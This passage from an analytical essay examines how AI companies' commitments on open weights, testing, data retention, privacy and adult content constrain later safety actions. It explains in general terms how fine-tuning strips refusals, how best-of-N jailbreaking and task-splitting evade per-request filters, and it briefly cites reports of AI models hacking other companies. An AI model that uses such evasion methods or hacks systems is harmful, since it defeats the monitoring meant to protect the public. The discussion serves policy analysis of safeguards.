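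A Microsoft spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* that an agreement with the European Commission legally prevented the company from doing what Apple had done. In December 2009, at the end of a long competition dispute, Microsoft had published an undertaking on how its products would work with rivals' products. In it, Microsoft promised to document the Windows interfaces that its own security products use and to make them available to other security companies.

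The Commission rejected the explanation. A spokesperson replied that Microsoft was free to decide on its business model and adapt its security to new threats, provided it respected competition law. The Commission added that Microsoft had never raised a security concern with it, before or after the failure.

The wording favours the Commission. Microsoft had promised equal access, but that passage didn't guarantee anyone access to the kernel. If Microsoft had moved its own security products out of the kernel, it could have asked its rivals to leave as well. But Microsoft had some grounds for caution. When it restricted changes to the kernel in some versions of Windows in the mid-2000s, the security firms Symantec and McAfee complained loudly, and Microsoft agreed to build new interfaces for them. Closing the kernel would have meant weakening its own product for a time, building a good substitute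 and persuading regulators that the motive wasn't to hurt competitors, all of which was easy to put off when no disaster had shown the need for it.

The undertaking made a safety improvement harder but did not forbid it. An AI company could be in the same position if it promised outside developers the same models that its own products use. It could still restrict a dangerous capability, but only by restricting it in its own products too. That requirement is useful when the company might be tempted to present a commercial decision as a safety measure. It becomes a problem if staff need a capability for defence, such as finding software flaws, that would be dangerous to sell to everyone. A promise of equal access would need an exception for that case.

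After the failure, Microsoft began working with CrowdStrike and other security companies on a version of Windows in which their products could run outside the kernel. It planned to give some of them a private preview in July 2025. The 2009 undertaking had always allowed this, provided Microsoft gave its rivals the same interfaces its own products used.

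## Releasing model weights and promising to keep releasing them

If a company has published a model's weights, a developer who is afraid of losing the model can run it without the company's help. People often call these open-weight models "open source", although their makers rarely publish the training data.

A company can commit itself to open weights by releasing a model's weights, which it can never undo, or by promising to release the weights of future models. The promise is much less binding because the company can break it, though developers would then trust it less.

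### Safety actions after publication

On 15 October 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model built mainly for programming and other long tasks. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), people could download it from four websites that day or buy access from seven hosting companies. It could also run on two Apple desktop computers.

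If Meta later found that the model was dangerously good at designing weapons, it could delete its own files and ask the other websites hosting it to do the same. The reputable ones would probably agree, but Meta could do nothing about copies on private disks. Other companies also make and share their own versions, such as Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, which is converted to run on people's own machines. At about four bits per parameter, the model takes up roughly 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

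Meta could restrict the model through its licence, which most businesses would respect but criminals would ignore. It also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. The hosting companies can add filters, though these don't apply to someone who runs the model at home.

Monitoring is even harder, because Meta can't see what people do with their own copies and might first learn of a danger from the police or the news. A company that publishes weights therefore loses some of its ability to discover a problem as well as its ability to fix it.

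Once Meta has released a model's weights, it can change the model only by publishing a better version and hoping people switch. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open-source software has proved more secure because many people look for flaws and users can easily upgrade. But people install security updates to protect themselves, while a safety update to an AI model often protects other people from the user, and anyone planning an attack will keep the old version.

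Publishing a model's weights leaves only one of the five safety actions intact, which is delay, and a company can use it only for the next model. A promise to keep publishing weights puts pressure on the company not to delay that model either.

The model's size gives some protection for now, because few people own two desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each to run it on, and a model this large is awkward to retrain. These obstacles deter a curious individual more than an organised group, and they will deter both less as hardware gets cheaper.

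### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stability AI could not delay the release of a new version of the image generator Stable Diffusion on its own, because several parties had the weights and any of them could publish them. University researchers and the company Runway had developed the model, and Stability AI had paid for the computing. In October 2022, Stability AI was holding back version 1.5, partly over concerns about misuse, when Runway published it. Stability AI asked the model-sharing site Hugging Face to take the files down, then dropped the request.

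A month later Stability AI released version 2.0, after removing most explicit images from the training data. Vincent (2022) described the complaints that followed in *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder and users are mad*. Users who disliked the change could keep using version 1.5, so unlike GPT-4o's admirers, they didn't need to persuade the company to reverse it.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 contained links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, he recommended that websites stop distributing, where feasible, models based on version 1.5 that had no added safeguards.

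Runway deleted its copy of the model from Hugging Face in late August 2024 without a public explanation. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working, but people who had already saved copies could keep using them. One group put up a mirror on Hugging Face, so developers only had to change an address in their code to get their programs working again.

### Meta's promise, 2024 to 2026

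Meta began publishing its Llama models in February 2023 and became the best-known American supporter of open weights. In a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg came close to promising that Meta would keep publishing them. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes two of the essay's arguments. Zuckerberg expected AI to stay so competitive that publishing any one model wouldn't give away a massive advantage. He also thought open models would be safer, because governments and large institutions would have similar models and more computing power than any criminal.

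Meta had commercial reasons to take this view. It earned its money from advertising and didn't sell access to models, so giving them away cost it little revenue. Outside developers also improved its tools, and Meta avoided depending on a rival's model.

A year later, Zuckerberg was more guarded. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a memo published at the end of July 2025, he warned that AI beyond human ability would bring new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a sign that the company might be preparing to publish less.

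On a call with investors the same day, Zuckerberg said that his thinking hadn't particularly changed and that Meta had always published some models and kept others private. But according to Engadget, he added that some models were becoming too large for most people to use, so publishing them might mainly help competitors. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 essay, which had played down that worry. He also mentioned safety, so both explanations for the later reversal were public before Meta had the model in question.

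That model was Muse Spark, which Meta released on 8 April 2026 without its weights. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, pointed out that it was even more closed than rivals' paid models, since only selected partners could use it through an API. Meta said it hoped to open future versions. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg similarly said that the Muse family would include new open-source models.

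*Life After Llama* described concern among developers who had built projects on Meta's open models and called the change a significant loss for them. The software engineer Addy Osmani understood why a company might hesitate to publish such a capable model, but agreed with a commenter who called the decision a major fumble that Meta could still fix.

The damage was limited, however, because developers who had built on Llama could keep using it, whereas ChatGPT users lost a model they were using when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. The Llama developers lost the prospect of a free successor, but they could turn to Chinese open models. This may be why Meta could break with its practice and return to it four months later without having to win back everyone it had let down.

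Meta returned to open releases on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model that can run on a personal computer. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta would also release an open version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". In an essay published that day, Zuckerberg was less definite about the longer term. He wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" and that its independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them.

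Meta kept the promise 66 days later, with Muse Spark Open. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this was the promised model. Nine weeks stretches the phrase "coming weeks", but Meta did not break its word. Because it had promised only "a version of" the model and set no exact date, it also had room to give the model extra safety training before release.

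Meta had meanwhile launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company generally didn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. In August, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) had described Muse Spark 1.2 as Meta's most advanced model on the market, but it no longer was by the time Meta released its weights.

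### Safety or business

According to telecomlive.in, Wang told Bloomberg in June 2026 that Meta kept Muse Spark closed for safety reasons. He said early training had "triggered some high risk areas", particularly in biology, and that Meta couldn't safely contain those risks in an open release.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, had already rated the model's chemical and biological risk "high" before safeguards, so he hadn't invented the finding to excuse the decision. Meta's framework allowed a release only if safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

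Releasing the weights would also have weakened Meta's safeguards. Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, built systems to detect people who kept trying, and monitored users' behaviour over long periods. Detection and monitoring work only while Meta runs the model, so an open release would have kept only the refusals, which people can train away.

The model refused 98 percent of the requests in one biology test, but Meta ran that test on the complete system it hosted for users, so the result is a poor guide to what the weights alone would do. In a test of general forbidden requests, an automated attacker that adapted its approach over several messages succeeded 44.6 percent of the time without modifying the weights.

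The safety explanation is credible but incomplete. Biological risk is a reason to withhold weights, but a much weaker reason to limit the API to a few partners, since Meta could have monitored paying customers too. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* suggested a commercial motive, as Meta's enormous spending on computing and staff had to start paying for itself. Publishing a competitive model would also have helped rivals more than publishing Llama 4, which had performed poorly.

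The return to open weights is harder to explain by safety alone. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026) noted that Meta had withheld Muse Spark's weights on safety grounds earlier in the year, and that Chinese open models had improved rapidly since. Nolan thought Meta might be trying to regain momentum after falling short of OpenAI and Anthropic, and hoping openness would win support from users and the government. All of this gave Meta a reason to want the release, whether or not the biological danger had shrunk.

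Kitson adds a legal motive, since the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. But the exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risks, and Muse Spark Open may well be large enough to count as one. Meta also released it under its own licence with limited commercial terms, so it may not qualify as open source under the Act. The exemption better fits Glimmer, which came with a standard open-source licence.

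Meta's safety case for Muse Spark Open relies largely on additional training. Meta says this training produced strong safeguards in every risk category it measured, and that the model met the thresholds in its framework. Those claims may be right, but the announcement describes no test of how long the safeguards last when someone tries to train them away, and Meta promised to publish the full evaluation report later. Publishing the evidence after launch is a minor fault for a hosted model, because critics can still persuade the company to withdraw it. Meta can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, so critics could only persuade it not to release weights before the evidence next time.

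Zuckerberg's August essay has the same weakness. He argued that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and that if harmful examples appeared, "we should adjust our strategy". A company that hosts its models can respond this way. But once weights are released, a new strategy affects only later models, and the first harmful example may come from a model that thousands of people already have.

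No outsider can tell how much each motive mattered to Meta. A model that is commercially attractive to release but fails the safety criteria Meta's directors approved would be a revealing test. If Meta withheld the weights and published the reason, its earlier explanation would be much more credible.

### Safety work before release

A company that has promised open weights has to finish some safety work before launch that it could leave until afterward if it only hosted the model. It also has to guess what other people will do to the model over many years.

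In 2025, OpenAI prepared to release its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Altman announced the plan in March and postponed the release in June. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again for more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote. The company published the two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August.

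The delay set OpenAI back a few weeks and drew some teasing. Altman had promised a model without a firm date, so he could keep the option to wait without breaking the promise. Delaying would have been harder for a company that had committed to a launch date with partners.

Attackers could modify gpt-oss once its weights were released, so testing only the unmodified model would have missed the main danger. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as they could at biology and hacking. They gave the biology version access to a web browser, then compared these worst-case versions with other models.

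Both versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI also asked outside experts to review the method before the release. According to the model card OpenAI published with gpt-oss, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. Because releasing weights is irreversible, this kind of review can affect the decision only if it happens first.

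A worst-case test can still underestimate the risk. OpenAI's researchers knew the model well and had plenty of computing power, so in 2025 few attackers could have done better. But the weights will still be available in 2030, when people will have better training methods and data. OpenAI could allow for this by requiring a wide margin between the worst-case version and the danger threshold.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

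A company could also try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. Further training can easily undo a model's refusals, because the information is still in its weights. If the information was never there, an attacker has to supply it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data with text related to biological threats filtered out. Their filter worked in two stages, much like Anthropic's classifiers. A list of key terms picked out suspicious documents, and an AI classifier judged some of those more carefully. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

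The filtered models knew far less about biological threats and did no worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained them on up to 300 million tokens of text about such threats, or about 2,500 books, over as many as 10,000 steps. The models substantially resisted learning the material throughout. Safeguards that developers add at the end of training had generally failed within a few dozen steps of further training, and filtering outperformed the ones in this comparison by more than a factor of ten.

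The study also found that a model that hasn't memorised dangerous facts can still use them if somebody includes them in a question or connects the model to a search engine. Filtering therefore helps most against people who don't know where to look. Muse Spark Open has about 118 times as many parameters as the models in the study, and a larger model may be better at working out what the filter removed.

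Moonshot, a Chinese company that usually publishes its weights, similarly removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model on 23 October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that the removal reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

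The filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A model that can find a bug to fix it has learned most of what it needs to exploit the bug, and no company would remove all the programming from a model it wants to sell to programmers. The test result also doesn't show how much of the lost skill further training could restore.

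Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 12 days after it began offering the model. A gap like this lets the company watch how people misuse the hosted version and cancel the release if it finds something serious. Twelve days is short for that purpose, particularly when customers already expect the weights. The filtering doesn't seem to have hurt the model commercially. On 3 December, the model led all open-weight models on an index of general ability, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

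A company has to decide whether to filter its training data before the main part of training, often long before it knows how capable the model will be. Meta found the biological risk in Muse Spark during training, when filtering the data would have meant repeating much of that training. A company that expects to publish a model can plan the filtering from the start, and in that respect a standing promise of open weights can improve safety. The promise becomes dangerous if the company skips the filtering, finds a problem late and feels obliged to publish anyway.

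### The case for open weights

There are several good arguments for open weights, some of them about safety. Outside researchers who have the weights can study what happens inside a model, test it without asking permission and repeat one another's experiments. Researchers who use a closed model see only its answers, and the company may change the model halfway through a study. Much of what researchers know about how long safeguards survive further training comes from work on open models.

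Open weights also prevent a single company or government from controlling who may use AI and for what. In his August essay, Zuckerberg argued that if only one person had a superhumanly good lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but the courts would become fairer if everyone had one. He made the same argument about hacking, where widely available AI would help defenders repair their systems. He noted that Hugging Face had used open models to fix weaknesses after a recent security incident.

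People who distrust Meta can also accept this argument. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that says it has worked to destroy Meta's business model, reluctantly sided with Zuckerberg on open source. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), the group's lawyer Matt Lane said that shared access helps protect voting and benefits systems from AI-assisted attacks. But he wanted many competing open models, arguing that only Meta would gain if everyone used its models.

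The balance of power protects against some dangers better than others. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within hours, so defenders with good AI may keep up with attackers. A vaccine takes far longer to develop, test and distribute. Zuckerberg partly accepts this, since he wants governments to control dangerous physical materials and approve treatments faster. A company that releases a model before governments have done either is relying on defences that don't exist yet.

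Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, objected on different grounds. He pointed out to Chan and Ortutay that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something much smarter. His objection applies to closed models too, but open weights make the problem worse in one respect, because nobody could switch off every copy of a model that behaved this way.

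Releasing weights gives users continuity. A hotel that runs its own copy of a model can keep its booking assistant unchanged for ten years, whatever happens to the company that made it. A hospital can test a model once and know that the same model will answer its patients next year. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the people who loved the model would never have had to campaign for its return, but they would also still have a model that OpenAI had good reason to retire. Users can count on an open model only because its maker can't withdraw it, so no wording of the commitment can give them that continuity and also let the company withdraw the model.

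Supporters also argue that one more open model often adds little danger. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, closed models and existing open models, after allowing for existing defences. They found that most studies of misuse had not made this comparison properly.

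A single release decision should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of models already available. If a stronger open model is already available, withholding a weaker one protects almost nobody and loses all the benefits of openness. Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, which doesn't rule out stronger Chinese ones. If those models were already as useful to an attacker, releasing Muse Spark Open added little danger.

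But small increases in risk can add up. Suppose each new open model makes a certain kind of attack 5 percent easier than the one before. Every company could truthfully call its own contribution small, yet after ten releases the attack would be about 63 percent easier. The comparison also doesn't help the company that publishes the most capable model. That release sets a new baseline, which other companies can cite as a reason to publish too.

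A standing promise is therefore much safer for a company that stays behind the best open models than for one that wants to lead them. Meta has promised only "some" open models and keeps its strongest one closed, which should let it publish after others have had time to find the dangers. But Zuckerberg also wants American open models to be the best in the world. If Meta achieves that, it can no longer point to a stronger model that someone else has already released.

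## Guarantees about behaviour, privacy and freedom of use

Someone who runs an open model on their own computer doesn't need a promise of privacy, since nobody else sees the conversation. People who use a model on a company's servers have to trust the company's word that the model will behave well, that somebody has tested it and that staff won't read what they write.

AI companies make three kinds of guarantee. An output guarantee is about the model's behaviour, for example "it will never help anyone build a weapon". A process guarantee is about the company's own work, for example "we test for sycophancy before every release". A non-interference guarantee is about what the company won't do to its users, such as reading or keeping their conversations, or restricting what adults may ask for.

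### Why a model can't keep a promise of "never"

A language model generates text by repeatedly choosing the next token from many candidates, each with its own probability. Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely but rarely impossible, and nobody can list every prompt that might make it likely again.

A model that breaks a rule once in a million requests will break it a thousand times a day if it handles a billion requests a day. A filter that catches 99 percent of these failures still misses ten a day, or about one every two and a half hours.

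Testing can't establish "never" either. As a rule of thumb, if n trials produce no failures, one can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. To show that the model fails less than once in a billion requests, the company would need about 3 billion test requests without a failure. Even that would reveal little about how the model responds to attackers, who search for prompts that make it fail.

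A company can keep some strict promises about a model's behaviour by using ordinary software to limit what the model can do. If a hotel's booking assistant has no connection to the payment system, it can't issue a refund, whatever a guest persuades it to write. This works for actions but not for advice, where the harm comes from the text itself.

OpenAI made several promises about behaviour when it launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. It moves every user it identifies as under 18 to a version that avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*. It also offers alerts to parents whose child may be in serious danger. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reported that in tests by Common Sense Media, a tester posing as a 13-year-old talked about harming herself for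 15 minutes on an account linked to a parent without triggering an alert. Conversations of up to an hour on other accounts didn't trigger one either.

A few long conversations can't show how often the alerts fail, and Fowler found that some of the other protections worked. But a parent who trusts the alerts may watch a child less closely, so alerts that fail can leave the child less safe than having no alerts at all.

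An absolute promise also discourages a company from looking for failures, because each one it finds is evidence that its advertising is false. When eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, the company replied that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That is true, and a company that admits this from the start can publish its failure rate without contradicting itself.

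### Promises about testing

A company can keep a process guarantee even if the model later fails, because it controls its own work. But that work may not address the relevant danger. OpenAI put the HH version of GPT-4o through many tests, none of which measured sycophancy. A guarantee is much more useful if it names the danger, the test and the result that would stop a release.

The states' lawsuits accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). OpenAI answers that outside experts review its policies and the chatbot's behaviour. Both statements could be true, since experts can review a product whose testing is inadequate. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody has defined adequate testing. A claim that OpenAI had run a particular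 test before a particular release would be far easier to check.

Process guarantees are fairly safe to make, and laws such as California's now require some companies to publish theirs. But they can delay repairs. If a company promises four weeks of testing before it changes any model, then discovers that a model is giving dangerous medical advice, it has to leave the fault in place for those four weeks or break its promise. It can avoid this by writing the promise to exempt changes that only withdraw a model, restrict it or restore an earlier version.

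### Privacy and the detection of misuse

Companies have good reasons to promise privacy. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and crimes, and businesses give them trade secrets. A conversation that a company never stored can't leak, and staff can't browse it out of curiosity.

The same promises make some attacks harder to detect. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each version has a 1 in 500 chance of success, there is about an 86 percent chance that at least one in a thousand will succeed. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record may treat the successful version as harmless, even though a log of the whole series would make the attack obvious.

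An attacker can also split a task into innocent-looking pieces. In an example from Aleah Houze of OpenAI, reported in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), somebody asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then in another asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic attach exceptions to their deletion promises. OpenAI says it removes deleted data within 30 days unless it has security, safety or legal reasons to keep it longer, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI also says it may keep a copy of a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days "for safety purposes". When a business customer deletes a chat, Anthropic promises to remove it from its storage within 30 days. But if Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, the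 company may keep the text for two years and the safety scores for seven. It applies the same periods to flagged chats on its consumer plans.

| Service | Normal rule | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | Deleted chats disappear within 30 days | Security, safety, fraud and legal duties |
| OpenAI API with zero retention | OpenAI keeps nothing after it answers | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse |
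| Anthropic, most business products | Deleted chats disappear within 30 days | Flagged chats for up to 2 years |
| Anthropic's strongest models, business default | Anthropic keeps everything for 30 days | Longer for safety investigations and legal duties |

These exceptions preserve most of the company's ability to investigate, but an innocent user whose chat triggers the filter by mistake may lose two years of privacy without knowing it.

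OpenAI has widened an exception to its promise to delete customer conversations. In 2025 it told large business and university customers that it would delete their conversations within 30 days unless the law required otherwise. In May 2026, ConductAtlas recorded a change that lets OpenAI keep them longer if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or anyone else from harm.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

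Some business customers had a stricter arrangement called zero data retention, under which the AI company stores neither their prompts nor the model's answers. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering it for its strongest models. These were Claude Fable 5, which was on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for approved partners. Anthropic would instead keep every prompt and answer for 30 days, even when customers used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

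Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that staff can't normally read retained conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers can, for example when an automated system has flagged something, and a log they can't alter records every access. Older models stayed under their existing terms, so a customer could keep zero retention by giving up the newest models. But Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* told customers who had negotiated zero retention that the retention requirement overrode their existing agreements.

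Anthropic wrote in a risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. But it said the rule was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

Its main competitor, OpenAI, did the opposite on 19 August. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it called zero retention "a clear promise" and announced a way to keep it. Under the new system, conversations stay on computers the customer controls, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across conversations and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected problem.

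About two weeks later Anthropic backed away from its requirement (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). It announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable until the system was ready. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company designed the system with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. Many had told Anthropic that rules about who may see confidential information made it hard for them to use models that required retention. OpenAI's announcement probably added pressure, but work with so many customers must have begun earlier.

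For the months in between, Anthropic accepted a risk that it had just called essential to address, though it did limit that risk. Customers can use the temporary arrangement only for their own internal software, the filters that check each request keep running, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the company may withdraw the arrangement, "including in response to misuse". A customer who accepts those terms can't reasonably feel betrayed if Anthropic withdraws the arrangement.

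Both new systems rely on the customer to investigate. Anthropic sends its alerts to the customer, whose staff decide what happened. This works better for a bank whose passwords were stolen than for a business planning an attack. OpenAI gets a brief signal that it can act on, but a category and a severity score may not be enough to tell a security tester from a criminal. Storage that the customer controls also protects the public only if the customer can't secretly delete the evidence.

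Promises about who can read data or where it is stored can make monitoring difficult, but a promise about how a company will use data needn't limit monitoring. Anthropic writes that it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission "and never will". It can keep that promise and still monitor the data for attacks. Read literally, though, the promise would stop it from training a misuse filter on a business customer's flagged conversations without permission. Its older consumer policy expressly allowed such training on consumers' flagged conversations.

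### The court that ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats

A court can also prevent a company from keeping a promise to delete data. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT conversations preserved as possible evidence. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.* ordered OpenAI to keep all output data that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025).

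VentureBeat reported that OpenAI obeyed the order from mid-May but didn't tell users until 5 June. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI said that the order "fundamentally conflicts with the privacy commitments we have made to our users". Its terms had always made an exception for legal duties, but many people who pressed the delete button had presumably never read it.

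OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations lasted about four and a half months and ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI slams New York Times for demanding ChatGPT logs*. It stored these chats separately and let only a small legal and security team see them.

The order didn't affect customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. This is a strong argument for never storing sensitive data, and it points to a drawback of every safety log. If a company keeps conversations for 30 days to catch hackers, a court can demand them or order the company to keep them much longer. An honest deletion promise therefore has to mention court orders, and a company that receives a preservation order should tell users at once so they can stop entering information they want deleted.

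### "Treat adult users like adults"

Promises of freedom limit a company's ability to restrict a model, much as promises of privacy limit monitoring. On 14 October 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT too restrictive in trying to protect people with mental health problems. eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Yet Again* quotes his plan to "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". He also said that from December ChatGPT would offer more, including erotica, to adults who had proved their age, on the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults".

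OpenAI made the announcement while it was under scrutiny for how ChatGPT affected its users (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*). The announcement also committed the company to a date before it had a reliable way to tell adults from children.

OpenAI responded with age prediction software, which estimates whether a user is under 18. Even a good system makes many mistakes at ChatGPT's scale. Suppose a billion people use ChatGPT, 100 million are under 18, and the system mistakes 5 percent of minors for adults. Five million minors would then have access to erotica. If the system also mistakes 2 percent of adults for minors, OpenAI would ask 18 million adults to prove their age. OpenAI can reduce either number by accepting an increase in the other, but it can't bring both to zero. Requiring identity documents from everyone who wants the adult version would protect more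 minors but give users less privacy.

OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT's adult mode in December. An executive had moved the date to the first quarter of 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. On 29 January, OpenAI said it had rolled out age prediction in most markets to support the adult version. In March it dropped the target date and said other improvements had higher priority. A spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* said the company still believed in the principle, "but getting the experience right will take more time".

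On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. Staff, advisers and investors had all objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September there was still no date, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) in the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica.

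Altman's promise turned out to bind OpenAI only weakly. Nobody had used the feature, so nobody could grow attached to it or build a business on it, and OpenAI suffered little visible damage beyond some mocking headlines. If it had launched in December and discovered the same problems in March, it would have had to take erotic companions away from people who had become fond of them, as Replika did. The delays were embarrassing, but they made it easier for OpenAI to back out. Research on attachment would have been even more useful before the announcement.

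The principle of treating adults like adults may outlast the feature. OpenAI has repeated it several times, and users can judge every later restriction by it. An adult whose conversation OpenAI passes to a more cautious model can object that the company isn't treating them like an adult. OpenAI could have answered that objection if it had adopted a narrower principle, that adults may choose their subject unless the company sees signs of a crisis or a danger to someone else.

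Some of the work served safety anyway, because OpenAI also uses age detection to put teenagers on the stricter version of ChatGPT.

### Tesla's promise of self-driving hardware

Unlike OpenAI with its adult mode, Tesla charged customers for a capability that didn't exist yet. On 19 October 2016, it announced that every car it was now making had the hardware needed for full self-driving, at a level of safety well above a human driver's. Buyers could pay $3,000 in advance for the software, on top of $5,000 for a more modest driver-assistance package. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, expected a car to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

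The claim was partly a forecast, because nobody had written the software for full self-driving and so nobody knew how much computing power it would take. In 2019 Tesla introduced a much faster computer of its own design and installed it free of charge for customers who had bought the self-driving package. When Tesla later offered self-driving by monthly subscription, it charged owners of older cars $1,500 for the new computer, and then $1,000, though they thought their cars already had the hardware they needed. At $1,000 each, 100,000 free replacements would be worth $100 million.

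Tesla had meanwhile repeated the claim for cars with the 2019 computer, and the problem came back. Tesla began fitting a fourth generation of hardware in 2023, and Musk said that putting the new hardware into older cars wouldn't make economic sense. In January 2025 he admitted that Tesla would have to upgrade the older computers of customers who had bought self-driving. He said the work would be "painful and difficult" and that he was glad not many people had bought the package.

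The promise probably affected Tesla's engineering too. In 2023 Musk said that software for the new hardware would lag by at least six months because the company was concentrating on the older cars. Adding a new kind of sensor would have been even more awkward than replacing a computer. If Tesla had decided that its cars needed lidar, the laser-based distance sensor that companies such as Waymo use, it would have conceded that hundreds of thousands of customers had bought the wrong hardware. Musk had other reasons for preferring cameras, including cost, so the promise may only have strengthened a decision he would have made anyway.

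In August 2025, a federal judge in California let groups of Tesla buyers sue together over the hardware claim, nearly nine years after Tesla made it. An AI company that sells subscriptions by promising a future ability takes a similar risk. If the ability proves dangerous or needs safeguards that make it slower, the company will already have spent the money of customers who are waiting for it. Tesla could have sold the cars based on what they could do in 2016, described the rest as a goal, and offered a refund if it failed.

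### How US law makes a public statement binding

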